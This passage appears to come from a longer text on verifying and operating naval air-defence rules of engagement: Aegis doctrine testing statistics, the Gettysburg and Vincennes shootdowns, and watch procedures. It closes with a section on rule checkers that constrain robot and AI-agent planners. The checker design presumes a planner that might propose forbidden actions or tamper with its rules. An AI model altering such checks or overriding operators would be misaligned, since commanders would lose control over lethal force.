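Ten yes-or-no conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and twenty make 1,048,576. A computer can run either set quickly, but deciding the right answer for each case takes much longer. At one minute per case, a lawyer would need 17 hours for ten conditions and about ten working years for twenty.

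Testers can avoid most of this work by checking a short prohibition against every case. The escort formula has six terms, so it has 64 cases:

may engage = D or [(A or H) and (not C or A) and (not N or F)].

Suppose the prohibition is "never engage a civil aircraft that is not attacking an escorted ship". The formula violates it in eight cases, all with D (self-defence) true. The violation is harmless if the aircraft is attacking the warship itself, but D can also be true when the aircraft has only shown hostile intent towards the warship. The standing rules permit self-defence against hostile intent, whereas the escort rule protects civil aircraft until they attack. Nobody had noticed this conflict when the formula was written, and the lawyer has to decide which rule prevails.

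Missing data adds a third value to each condition. The escort formula then has 3⁶ = 729 cases, and a formula with twenty conditions has about 3.5 billion, which is still feasible to test for simple rules. Testers who want fewer cases can use eight well-chosen ones to cover every pair of values among twenty yes-or-no conditions. However, the friendly jet in the Aegis example drew fire because six conditions were true at once, and a test designed around pairs might not include that case.

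Running every combination doesn't reveal wrong thresholds, because each case starts with a label such as "low" already set to true or false. Testers should therefore add values on both sides of each threshold, such as 199 and 201 metres a second for a speed threshold of 200. Running every combination also misses faults that depend on timing, such as those that occur when a label changes during an engagement. If a learned model supplies a label, the method tests the rules that use the label but not the model itself. Stumborg and colleagues consider exhaustive testing hopeless for systems whose behaviour is not fixed, because the number of possible configurations is practically infinite.

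### Replaying recorded traffic

In a replay, testers feed recorded tracks to the software under the new settings and list the engagements it would have started. The lawyer can then review cases involving real aircraft, including some that nobody thought to include in invented scenarios. Ships can collect recordings as they sail, but someone has to identify each listed track, which may be impossible months later.

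Few recordings contain an attack. If a recording starts with finished tracks, the replay skips detection and tracking, where false tracks arise. The pilots in a recording can't respond to a new warning or change course when the ship does.

An engineer who adjusts the settings until one month's recorded traffic produces no wrongful engagement can no longer use that month as a test. The final check needs recordings the engineer has not seen.

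### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the system wrongly engages a proportion p of tracks. The chance that n independent tracks pass without a wrongful engagement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper limit, testers set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single wrongful engagement raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 4,700 trials.

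Even a rate of 1 wrongful engagement in 1,000 is high for a war with many sorties. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in Iraq in 2003, so this rate would mean 41 wrongful engagements if each sortie exposed an aircraft once. To support a limit of one wrongful engagement over that many sorties, testers would need about 123,000 trials without one.

The formula also requires independent trials, each of which gives the system a fresh chance to fail. Software with fixed rules will give the same answer every time it receives the same recording, so 3,000 replays of one track count as one trial. Different aircraft in one exercise are only a little better, because they share routes, weather, IFF codes and briefings. Statisticians can make a rough correction with

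effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of tracks in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. Suppose 3,000 tracks come from 30 exercise days with 100 tracks each, and ρ is 0.1 (an invented figure). The effective number is about 275, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent.

Tests provide even less evidence about rare conditions. If 1 percent of aircraft have a failed transponder, 3,000 tracks include only about 30 such aircraft. Thirty trials without an error support an upper limit of roughly 10 percent on the error rate for that group, which would have included the Tornado. Testers can get more evidence with little extra work by deleting the IFF replies from all 3,000 recordings and running them again.

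A claimed limit on the rate of wrongful engagements has to be tested again in a new theatre, because the mix of traffic changes even when the settings and software stay the same. In an invented example, friendly jets that fly low without a working transponder make up 0.1 percent of home traffic, and the settings would wrongly engage 30 percent of them. In 3,000 trials at home, testers would expect 0.9 wrongful engagements and would have a 41 percent chance of seeing none. A test with none would have supported a limit of 0.1 percent. If such jets make up 5 percent of traffic in the new theatre, the overall rate of wrongful engagements there is 1.5 percent, which is 15 times that limit.

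### Simulation

Testers can use simulation to add the attackers that recordings lack. Kauderer's *Air-Directed Surface-to-Air Missile Study Methodology* describes studies at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory from 1995 to 1998 that examined whether ships could use airborne radar to engage cruise missiles far inland. The team linked detailed models from several laboratories and recalculated each missile's 40- to 45-minute flight every quarter of a second. An interception required seventeen events to succeed in the right order.

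The 1998 version also recommended which of three ships should fire. It sometimes recommended a ship twice as far away as another because the farther ship's interceptor would have less trouble with its seeker, and in one case it recommended a ship that had to fire behind itself. A person reading the list of ranking criteria would have struggled to predict these results, so simulation can reveal consequences that a read-back misses.

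The criteria included predicted success, time of interception and missiles remaining, with a coin toss as the last resort, but none covered authority to fire. When Kauderer's colleagues presented the results to senior officers, at least one general asked who was going to let the Navy shoot that far inland. Running the model could not have answered this question about its validity.

Running a simulation costs little, but showing that it behaves like the real ship is expensive because it requires live data. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) explains that the Navy must verify, validate and accredit a simulation before using it to evaluate a system. Accreditation concerns how closely the simulation resembles the ship, so an accredited simulation can still run settings that violate the ROE. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports in *Aegis Modernization Program*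 that the Navy does not expect to accredit its test bed for the newest Aegis version until fiscal year 2028.

### Running with weapons withheld

A crew can activate its doctrine statements with the firing key at red and let the system process real traffic. This tests the ship's own radar, transponder queries, data links and watch team together. The log records every engagement the system would have started.

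The main drawback is the time the test takes. If 1,000 aircraft pass in a month, collecting 3,000 tracks takes three months, and many of them will be the same airline flights on different days. The ship also gives up its automatic defence during the test, so another ship may have to protect it. If the system points a fire control radar at passing aircraft, they may attack it, as an F-16 attacked a Patriot radar in 2003. The test is also unlikely to include enemy missiles, and a crew that knows the system can't launch anything may be less careful than usual.

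Navy tracking exercises provide similar evidence about the equipment. In March 2025 the cruiser USS *Chosin* took part in several, some with the destroyer USS *Mustin* over a network that combines the ships' radar data. DOT&E reports that these exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network, though the public account does not specify them. Engineering faults aboard the *Chosin* also shortened the test. A U.S. Navy budget document for 2019 describes a requirement to test, before deployment, how each strike force's systems work together. The results go into guides for operators on their systems' limits.

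### Live fire

Only a live firing tests the whole sequence through to the interception, but it is dangerous. A target drone struck the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* during Aegis development tests, and DOT&E reported that the repairs delayed the cruiser's operational tests by about half a year. For close-range tests that are unsafe with a crew aboard, the Navy uses a remotely controlled former destroyer, the ex-*Paul F. Foster*. That ship does not carry Aegis, and Defense Daily reported an estimate of about $350 million to build and operate one that does.

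High costs keep the number of trials small. A 2022 assessment of self-defence for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* drew on three live firings, according to the fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems*. The results are classified. Even if all three succeeded, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63 percent.

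(The shortcut 3/n does not work for so few trials.) Because there are so few trials, the Navy relies on simulation to extend the results and needs live firings to check the simulation.

Live-fire tests do little to show whether the settings comply with the ROE, because range staff clear the area of airliners and everyone already knows which object is the target. Even if every interception succeeded, the tests would not show whether the settings protect a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

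### Doctrine settings in the public test reports

The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems* describes "major changes to engagement doctrine" and to the scheduling of weapons in Baseline 12, a new software version for carriers and amphibious ships. The Navy ran two development tests on land in December 2023 and March 2024 and planned to begin operational tests in fiscal 2027, so DOT&E made no assessment. None of the DOT&E reports cited here on Aegis, the *Ford* or the Ship Self-Defense System describes a fault in a doctrine setting. This is weak evidence that the settings were sound, because most performance results are classified.

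The reports show how easily test data can become outdated or go uncollected. The Navy planned to use ten firings from tests of the destroyer *Zumwalt* to validate the radar model in the *Ford* simulation. It then modified the *Zumwalt*'s radar, so the data no longer represented the radar on the *Ford*. It also changed how the *Ford* would use its defensive missiles, which was one reason DOT&E agreed to fewer firings. Early in 2025, unplanned maintenance prevented live firings aboard the *Ford* that were still needed for the simulation. According to DOT&E's *CVN 78 Gerald R. Ford-Class Nuclear Aircraft Carrier*, the Navy had not rescheduled them by the time the report was published. The ex-*Paul F. Foster* is due to leave service in fiscal 2029, and the Navy has not settled on a replacement.

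Ships have deployed without this evidence. In 2022 some carriers and amphibious ships were sailing with workarounds for known faults, and DOT&E noted that no operational test had validated those workarounds. A few years earlier, DOT&E warned that the Navy was deploying one group of landing ships with "unknown self-defense capabilities". These findings concern equipment and software more than ROE. But a captain who deploys with an untested system can't know whether S = T, however well the lawyer has checked the settings on paper.

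GAO also found that Navy policy does not ensure that organisations representing the fleet consistently take part in the teams that plan the tests. Without them, testers may choose settings that captains would not use. The Navy rejected GAO's recommendation on this point.

### CNA's checklist

Stumborg and colleagues offer a ready-made list for the last review before use. They collected 565 "risk elements" from documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, wrote each one as a question, and sorted them into 13 categories. A commander's lawyer selects the questions that fit the mission. Where the answer is unfavourable, the commander reduces the risk, accepts it or doesn't use the system. These paraphrased questions apply well to settings:

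| Question from the CNA list | Application to the invented Aegis statement |
|---|---|
| Does the target selection expire during the mission? | An operator's "missile" label should lapse if the track disappears and returns |
| Can the system still engage a target that leaves the approved area? | Testers run a track across the boundary |
| Did testers push the system to its breaking point? | The crew learns how many tracks delay the display |
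| Did tests use a fully representative sample of operators? | New watch teams take part, not only the best one |
| Do the commander's lawyers understand the technology well enough? | The lawyer predicts the read-back cases |

The questions are useful reminders, but most have no pass mark. One asks whether anyone has identified a threshold for adequate testing, but leaves the user to choose it. Stumborg and colleagues also limit the list to legal and ethical risks, so a ship could satisfy every selected question and still have too few interceptors or a radar that loses low targets. A careless reviewer could answer "yes" on weak evidence, such as training that never covered false alarms, like that of the Patriot crews in 2003.

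### Acceptance criteria

A commander could apply the following criteria to a statement that fires automatically. The pass marks are invented.

| Criterion | Pass mark | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Lawyer and commander agree with the result in all 30 read-back cases | Rewrite the rule or the statement |
| Structure | No unresolved conflict, no dead rule, and a named person for every gap | Keep the affected statements inactive |
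| Prohibitions | No violation in any combination, including missing values | Keep the statement inactive |
| Wrongful engagements | None in 3,000 effectively independent tracks from this theatre, with IFF replies and again without them | Use Auto SM |
| Missiles | The intended response to 95 percent of simulated missiles of each known type, in an accredited simulation | Assign the missed type to the crew |
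| Ship | Fourteen days with weapons withheld and no unexplained engagement | Find the cause and repeat |
| Currency | The same software, settings, ROE and area as in the tests | Repeat the tests that the change affects |

A good score against missiles can't compensate for a violated prohibition.

A limit of one wrongful engagement per 1,000 aircraft is less strict than it looks. If 1,000 aircraft pass during a one-month approval, a system that meets the limit could still be expected to engage one of them wrongly. To show that the expected number is below 0.01, testers would need 300,000 tracks without a wrongful engagement, which would take 25 years at 1,000 aircraft a month. No commander can wait that long, so the design has to provide most of the protection. For the repaired Aegis statement, testers can run every combination of inputs to show that the logic never fires automatically without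 an operator's "missile" label, then focus their trials on how often operators mislabel aircraft.

If an attack seems likely before the tests are complete, the commander can activate the statement in Auto SM, so that a wrong match can't launch a missile by itself.

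## Running and changing the settings in operation

Settings that pass every test can become unsafe within hours even if nobody changes a stored value. The approved settings are safe only if the ship's identification equipment works and the crew knows which settings are active. The original Aegis statement in the earlier example spares a returning jet only if its IFF reply, or a friendly label based on its Link 16 report, reaches the system.

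Suppose, with invented figures, that IFF fails to identify 2 percent of friendly jets and Link 16 misses 5 percent. If the failures are independent, one jet in 1,000 arrives unidentified. If Link 16 goes down completely, one in 50 does. If a software fault makes IFF miss 30 percent and a poor link misses 40 percent, about one in eight does, so when a carrier recovers 20 jets, its escort would be unable to identify two or three. The settings file and its checksum would be the same in all three cases.

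### The *Gettysburg* fires on two friendly jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* had trouble with both sources of identification. It was escorting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. On 22 December *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The Navy released a 152-page investigation report a year later, with names and many conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote from it.

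The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the strikes that the carrier's jets flew against Yemen three days later. The air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the air wing's air-defence brief for that night, and the brief did not reach every unit.

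According to Air Force Times, Link 16 failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis answered the strikes sooner than expected, and commanders sent some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the cruiser's watch came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

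Poor sensor coverage made that belief harder to correct. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shots. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s still in the air, labelled "unknown", for anti-ship cruise missiles. The cruiser launched both SM-2s between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

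Investigators held the captain responsible. In passages that The War Zone quotes, they call his decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him and add that action at several levels could have prevented it. Neither press account reports that an automatic mode fired. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little integrated training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake.

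The captain left the ship on 30 January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, but in *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) Navy officials describe a scheduled change of command. His departure is therefore weak evidence that the Navy punished him.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

A crew can make the same mistake even with good sensors. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, its Aegis system was correctly recording the airliner's altitude and civilian transponder code. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments. Analysts used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the engagement second by second.

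The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the Airbus took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The Airbus flew towards the ship and answered none of the radio warnings. Two SM-2 missiles hit it about seven minutes after take-off.

| Subject | What the data showed | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Only a civil code, 6760 in Mode III | Also a military code, 1100 in Mode II, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
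| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet (about 4,100 metres) at impact | Descending, with several people recalling 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Off the usual route and moving into an attack position |

The IFF error began when an operator manually selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, which set his console to accept replies from that area. This "range gate" stayed near Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew on. There it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The ship's main computer, which ties each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

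The officers heard correct reports of the airliner's height until it was about 28 kilometres away, then began to hear that it was descending. Fogarty thought the man making the reports might have read out ranges that others took for heights, or confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new data to fit what they already believe. One supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

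Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. If Crist was right, displaying the correct altitude on the big screens might have saved the airliner. Crowe's view implies that the ship would probably have fired at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer warnings.

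Fogarty concluded that the captain and his commander had chosen the correct ROE and applied them properly, and he recommended no change to them. Outside readers can't check this, because the public version of his report omits most of the rules. Fogarty judged the engagement by the information the captain received, which was that an F-14 was descending and ignoring warnings. If that information had been correct, self-defence would have been easy to justify.

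The *Gettysburg* investigators applied a stricter standard, judging the captain's decision against all the information available to him. By that standard, the correct height on a console in front of the air-defence adviser would have counted against the *Vincennes*'s captain. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But the captain was also directing a gun battle and had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes.

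### Settings, inputs, displays and judgment

Some of the problems aboard the *Vincennes* came from how the crew had set up its equipment, including the range gate and the display of the civil airway. The display showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) wide. The airliner was about 6 kilometres from the centre, well inside the airway, but the captain considered its distance from the line suspicious.

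The default label, which made a lack of identification a reason to fire, may have mattered more than the F-14 report. An operator marked the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, following a procedure whose name the censors removed. Crowe thought that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have kept that label and the crew would have done much the same.

Nobody outside the Navy can tell which doctrine statements were active, because the U.S. Department of Defense report leaves the findings under "Combat Systems Doctrine" blank. The captain turned the firing key and an operator pressed the button that authorised firing, so the doctrine statements did not launch the missiles on their own. For the *Gettysburg*, the findings quoted in the press do not list a threshold or a doctrine statement as a cause.

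The *Gettysburg*'s problems were mainly in its inputs and displays. Its IFF data did not always match the radar picture it shared with other ships, and the Link 16 messages in which aircraft report their own positions had a fault. Operators saw out-of-date IFF returns and tracks that spiralled, and encrypted military replies sometimes failed to appear. When a jet showed no reply, an operator could not tell whether it had not sent one or the system had lost it. On the *Vincennes*, the sensors worked, but the large screens that the captain and his advisers used could not show altitude.

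The Station HYPO blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that the *Gettysburg*'s missile system automatically queries a target before each shot and will not fire if the target returns a valid encrypted reply. If this is right, the ship had a last safeguard, but it relied on the same IFF equipment as the label, so a single fault could cause both to fail.

Better judgment might have prevented either shootdown. Aboard the *Vincennes*, an officer stood up and announced a possible commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The air-defence adviser passed on reports that the airliner was descending without checking his own console, which showed it climbing. The *Gettysburg*'s crew skipped steps that should have stopped the shots, according to a Navy officer quoted by The War Zone. But to catch the error, the ship's operators would have had to doubt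 equipment they believed was working.

### Handing over the watch and reporting faults

The War Zone reports that the operators on watch when the *Gettysburg* fired did not know its IFF system was not working, and that the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats an account that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The figure is second-hand, but at that rate there would be about two breakdowns in a four-hour watch, and a crew could easily stop treating them as unusual.

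An incoming officer needs to know which statements are active and in which mode, the position of the firing key, when each approval ends and which inputs are unreliable. The officer also needs a count from the carrier of friendly aircraft still in the air. If the watch thinks they have all landed, it will not recognize any remaining track as friendly. Checking all this against the console is safer than relying on the outgoing officer's memory.

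Track numbers can go out of date too. Iran Air 655 first appeared on the *Vincennes*'s data link as track 4474 and then became 4131. A few minutes later, an operator who selected 4474 got a different aircraft, about 200 kilometres away. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link as a cause of the shootdown, but a new watch officer whose predecessor had said "watch 4474" would have followed the wrong aircraft.

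An "IFF degraded" report is of little use unless the officer knows which conclusions it undermines. A crew could list those conclusions in advance, as in these invented entries.

| Fault | What the crew may wrongly conclude | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| IFF replies do not reach the display | The track is not friendly | Treat a missing reply as no information, and move automatic statements to Auto SM |
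| Link 16 position reports stop | No friendly aircraft is there | Ask the carrier by radio which aircraft are still up |
| The radar covers less sky during a helicopter landing | A track that first appears close in must be a low missile | Check its height and speed, and ask whether another ship already had it |

A jet that first appears at 20 kilometres because the radar was not covering its sector can look much like a missile that has just crossed the horizon. The public accounts do not establish that the reduced coverage misled the *Gettysburg*'s crew in this way.

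### Changing or suspending a setting

Moving every statement to Auto SM slows the ship's defence. Houthi missiles and drones were attacking the strike group that evening, and any delay by the *Gettysburg* could have let one through. A captain could limit the change to the carrier's return corridor and to the half hour in which the jets land. The ship would then be slower only against missiles from that direction, though an enemy who noticed the pattern could exploit it.

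A partial suspension can also be easy to undo by accident. The U.S. Department of Defense report records that one of the *Vincennes*'s two Phalanx guns was out of action and the other was in automatic air-defence mode with "hold fire" on. Anyone who lifted the hold would have allowed the gun to fire automatically, even if they had forgotten its mode. The standby order for Patriot launchers in 2003 created the same risk. For a long suspension, a crew should change the mode and keep the hold for emergencies.

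A captain can weaken the checks on a weapon system just by reassigning officers. For the Persian Gulf deployment, the *Vincennes*'s captain moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat, where he also had to handle radio reports. A less experienced officer took over the ship's own air-defence post and acted largely as a console operator. Crist considered the reorganisation sound but thought, in hindsight, that it had removed a double check. Fogarty recommended strengthening the air-defence post and writing the new arrangement into the ship's standing battle doctrine. For the same reason, an approval that relies on a second officer to check each label should lapse if that officer is reassigned.

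### Keeping several ships consistent

In both shootdowns, someone in another American unit had better information than the people who fired. Two crew members of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 33 kilometres from the *Vincennes*, recognised Flight 655 as a commercial flight, and the frigate's captain judged it no threat. In the Red Sea, the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly units, on what the group had been treating as a cruise missile.

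Software could compare labels between ships. If one ship labels a track friendly or civil and another labels it hostile, the system could alert both crews and block automatic fire until a person decides. It should not block manual fire as well, because then one wrong "friendly" label could stop the whole group from firing at an incoming missile. The comparison also needs a working data link, and Link 16 was among the systems that failed on the *Gettysburg*.

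When a ship rejoins a group, its crew can compare its software version, IFF codes, zones, active statements and ROE with the other ships' in a few minutes. Differences in how crews work take longer to find. A strike group official told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise of more than two days, because crews had no chance to try another way when something didn't work. On the night of the shootdown, the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information, a problem that comparing settings files would not have revealed.

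### Stopping fire

As word spread that the *Gettysburg* might be firing on friendly aircraft, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer running a command centre's watch, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have prevented the second shot. Even that might not have worked, since The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

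In common US air-defence usage, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles in flight continue. "Hold fire" also tells the crew to destroy missiles in flight if they can, so it is the only one of the two orders that can help a pilot who already has a missile coming at him.

The *Vincennes* data show how little time there is to stop a missile after launch. The airliner was 10 nautical miles from the ship at launch and 8 at impact. At 385 knots, it covered those 2 miles in about 19 seconds. In that time, somebody would have had to notice the mistake, report it on a circuit that others could hear, and get an operator to press the abort button. An order that has to pass through a staff on another ship will usually arrive too late.

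A better arrangement is to let any member of the watch call a hold. The officer with the firing key turns it to red, the missile operator aborts the interceptor, and the crew asks questions afterwards. A mistaken hold during a raid is also dangerous, because an incoming missile at 300 metres a second flies 3 kilometres in ten seconds. Crews can limit the risk by holding fire on a single track or sector. They also need a clear channel. On the *Vincennes*, so many operators used the internal command circuit that people struggled to get information across.

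### Updating Aegis during a war

Crews can work around a software fault but can't repair it. At the Navy's briefing on the *Gettysburg* investigation, which The War Zone attended, an officer said that the sustained fighting, which involved more than 30 surface warships, had exposed faults in the Aegis code, some of which put crews at risk. The IFF fault aboard the *Gettysburg* affected other ships "across the board". Navy staff and contractors identified and fixed it together, and a senior officer said that the Navy had spent over $55 million on Aegis corrections since the shootdown. The Navy's surface warfare development centre also led 15 training initiatives.

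These are the Navy's own statements, and the amount spent doesn't show how well the corrections work. The *Gettysburg* already had the latest version of Aegis before the shootdown, according to the American Homefront Project (2025), so having the latest version does not rule out such an incident. The officers described corrections to code but did not say whether engagement thresholds or standard doctrine statements also changed. Defense-Aerospace cites unnamed industry sources who say that deployed ships could not wait for the routine update cycle.

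There is a strong case for correcting a dangerous fault quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carrier recovers 60 jets a day and the fault leaves one in 500 without a friendly label. If the old software stays in use during a 14-day test of the correction, it would fail to label about 1.7 jets as friendly.

But each update changes the system that the commander approved. The invented approval record for the Aegis statement named a software version, so a new version would end the approval. The invented acceptance criteria also required 14 days with weapons withheld. A captain under missile attack could not accept that requirement, because a ship that received an update every 30 days would spend almost half its time in the test, and one that received an update every ten days would never finish it.

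Engineers can do part of the work in hours by running the same recordings through the old and new versions and listing each track that the two treat differently. A correction to IFF should change some "unknown" tracks to "friendly" and little else. If an unidentified aircraft has become "hostile", or a missile no longer qualifies for engagement, the ship should keep the old version until somebody explains the change. Recordings from the Red Sea are useful because they contain real attacks, but they mostly show Houthi weapons, and a version tuned to those may do worse against another enemy's weapons.

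Installing the update on one ship first limits the damage from a bad correction, but the group then runs two versions, and its ships may label the same aircraft differently. Once the correction works, somebody has to cancel the crews' temporary measures. If a ship moved its statements to Auto SM because of the IFF fault and nobody moves them back, its defence against the next missile raid will be slower than its commander expects.

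## Encoding rules for robots and AI agents

An engineer can read a ship's Aegis doctrine statements and work out which tracks the system would fire on automatically. Nobody can do this for a robot that plans its own way to a goal, or for an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step and calls other software to carry it out. The possible actions are too many to list, and a model that has learned from examples contains no conditions to read. Designers therefore put the rules in a separate checker, which compares each proposed action with them and either blocks it or passes it to the motors and weapons.

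Let Q be the set of actions the planner might propose, and K the set that the checker would pass. The system can carry out only

S = Q ∩ K,

so S stays inside the ROE whenever K does, whatever Q contains. Engineers don't have to predict the planner. They do have to make sure that every command to a weapon goes through the checker, and that the planner can't alter the rules or the facts that the checker uses.

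### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose case for lethal robots Schieman disputed, set out such a design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) summarises the report's four recommendations. A robot should suppress any unethical actions it generates, and its behaviours should include ethical limits from the start. A component modelled on emotion should adjust the robot after an unethical act, and an adviser program should tell operators who is responsible for using the robot. Arkin called the report's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", in a passage that Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

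The "ethical governor" carries out the first recommendation. Its name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. Before the governor considers a target, somebody must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. It then works through these steps:

1. The robot's controller proposes a lethal action.
2. Software turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is in a designated kill zone". It counts a target as identified only if the certainty reaches a threshold that people set before the mission.
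3. The governor retrieves the active constraints. One store holds the laws of war, which change rarely and need a special two-key permission to edit. Another holds the ROE for the mission.
4. It tests the prohibitions. If any one applies, it blocks the action.
5. It tests the obligations. If none applies, it blocks the action.
6. It looks for a weapon and a firing position that would stop the target with the least collateral damage, and gives up if the damage would be too high for the target's military importance.
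7. If it has blocked the action, it reports the reason to the planner and the operator, and the robot continues its mission.

If B₁, B₂ and so on are the prohibitions and O₁, O₂ and so on the obligations, steps 2 to 5 amount to

fire = identified and not (B₁ or B₂ or ...) and (O₁ or O₂ or ...).

This has the same form as a set of Aegis firing statements whose restrictions always prevail, except that step 5 requires an obligation, and ROE mostly grant permissions. Under the escort rule, units "may engage" attacking aircraft, so the robot would never fire under it until somebody rewrote it as an order. This is a cautious default, but a drafter who tries to make the robot useful by turning every permission into an obligation removes the commander's choice to hold fire.

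The prototype included a prohibition on attacking cultural property, which applied when a target had been identified and was close to a cultural landmark. If nobody has entered a shrine in the robot's map, the second condition evaluates to false and the prohibition doesn't apply. As with the missing values in the escort formula, a gap in the data makes firing easier when a prohibition depends on the missing fact.

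Each constraint also has a switch that turns it on or off, partly so that an operator can override it. In a survey for the same project, Arkin found that 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a young American or western European man who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of wider opinion. A robot whose governor has an override switch has this right only while the relevant constraint is on, and whoever controls the switch needs authority over the ROE.

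Arkin's group ran the prototype in a simulation environment for robots. The design assumes that sensors will one day identify targets accurately and reliably measure the certainty of each identification, but the prototype didn't have to demonstrate this capability. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office paid $300,000 for the three-year project, and that it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the system.

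### Missions that people and machines can both read

The governor examines each action as it arises. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for checking the whole plan before the robot leaves. The researchers, most of whom work at the Naval Postgraduate School or Raytheon, model the robot's control on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out orders such as a rudder angle, the middle level runs tasks such as searching an area, and the top level takes the captain's role. The ethical rules belong mainly at the top level.

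At that level a mission is a chart of goals, and each goal has up to three exits. The robot takes the "succeed" exit when it achieves the goal, the "fail" exit when it can't recover, and the "constraint" exit when it detects that continuing would break a rule. The last two are separate because a broken engine and a forbidden target usually call for different next steps.

Suppose an uncrewed boat has five goals: search the area, identify a vessel, ask the commander, engage, and return. Only the "succeed" exit of "ask the commander" leads to "engage", so every route to an engagement includes the commander's approval. If somebody adds a shortcut from "identify" to "engage" for times when the radio fails, a program can find the unapproved route before launch. A lawyer can also find it by following the arrows on the chart.

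To make this possible, Brutzman and colleagues write the mission in a structured language that software can turn into program code or a diagram. They also translate it into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. The ontology records, for instance, which goals a vehicle can carry out and which constraints it can recognise. A logic program then tests whether the vehicles can perform their goals, whether any possible course of the mission would break a constraint, and whether at least one course could succeed.

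The ontology language treats anything missing from the file as unknown, not as false. If the rules require every engagement to have an approving officer and the drafter leaves the name blank, there may be no error, because the logic allows the inference that an unlisted officer exists. Two names can also be treated as the same person unless the file states that they differ, which could defeat a rule that two officers must approve. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring another constraint language that avoids both problems.

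Their proofs depend on a declaration, made by the person who writes the mission file, that the vehicle can recognise an approaching breach. The logic doesn't test this declaration, so a boat that can't tell a fishing vessel from a patrol craft would pass validation if its file listed that ability. The group tested its control methods at sea on two underwater vehicles over many years, but the 2022 paper reports no trial in which a vehicle applied rules on the use of force.

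### Numbered ROE for a language model

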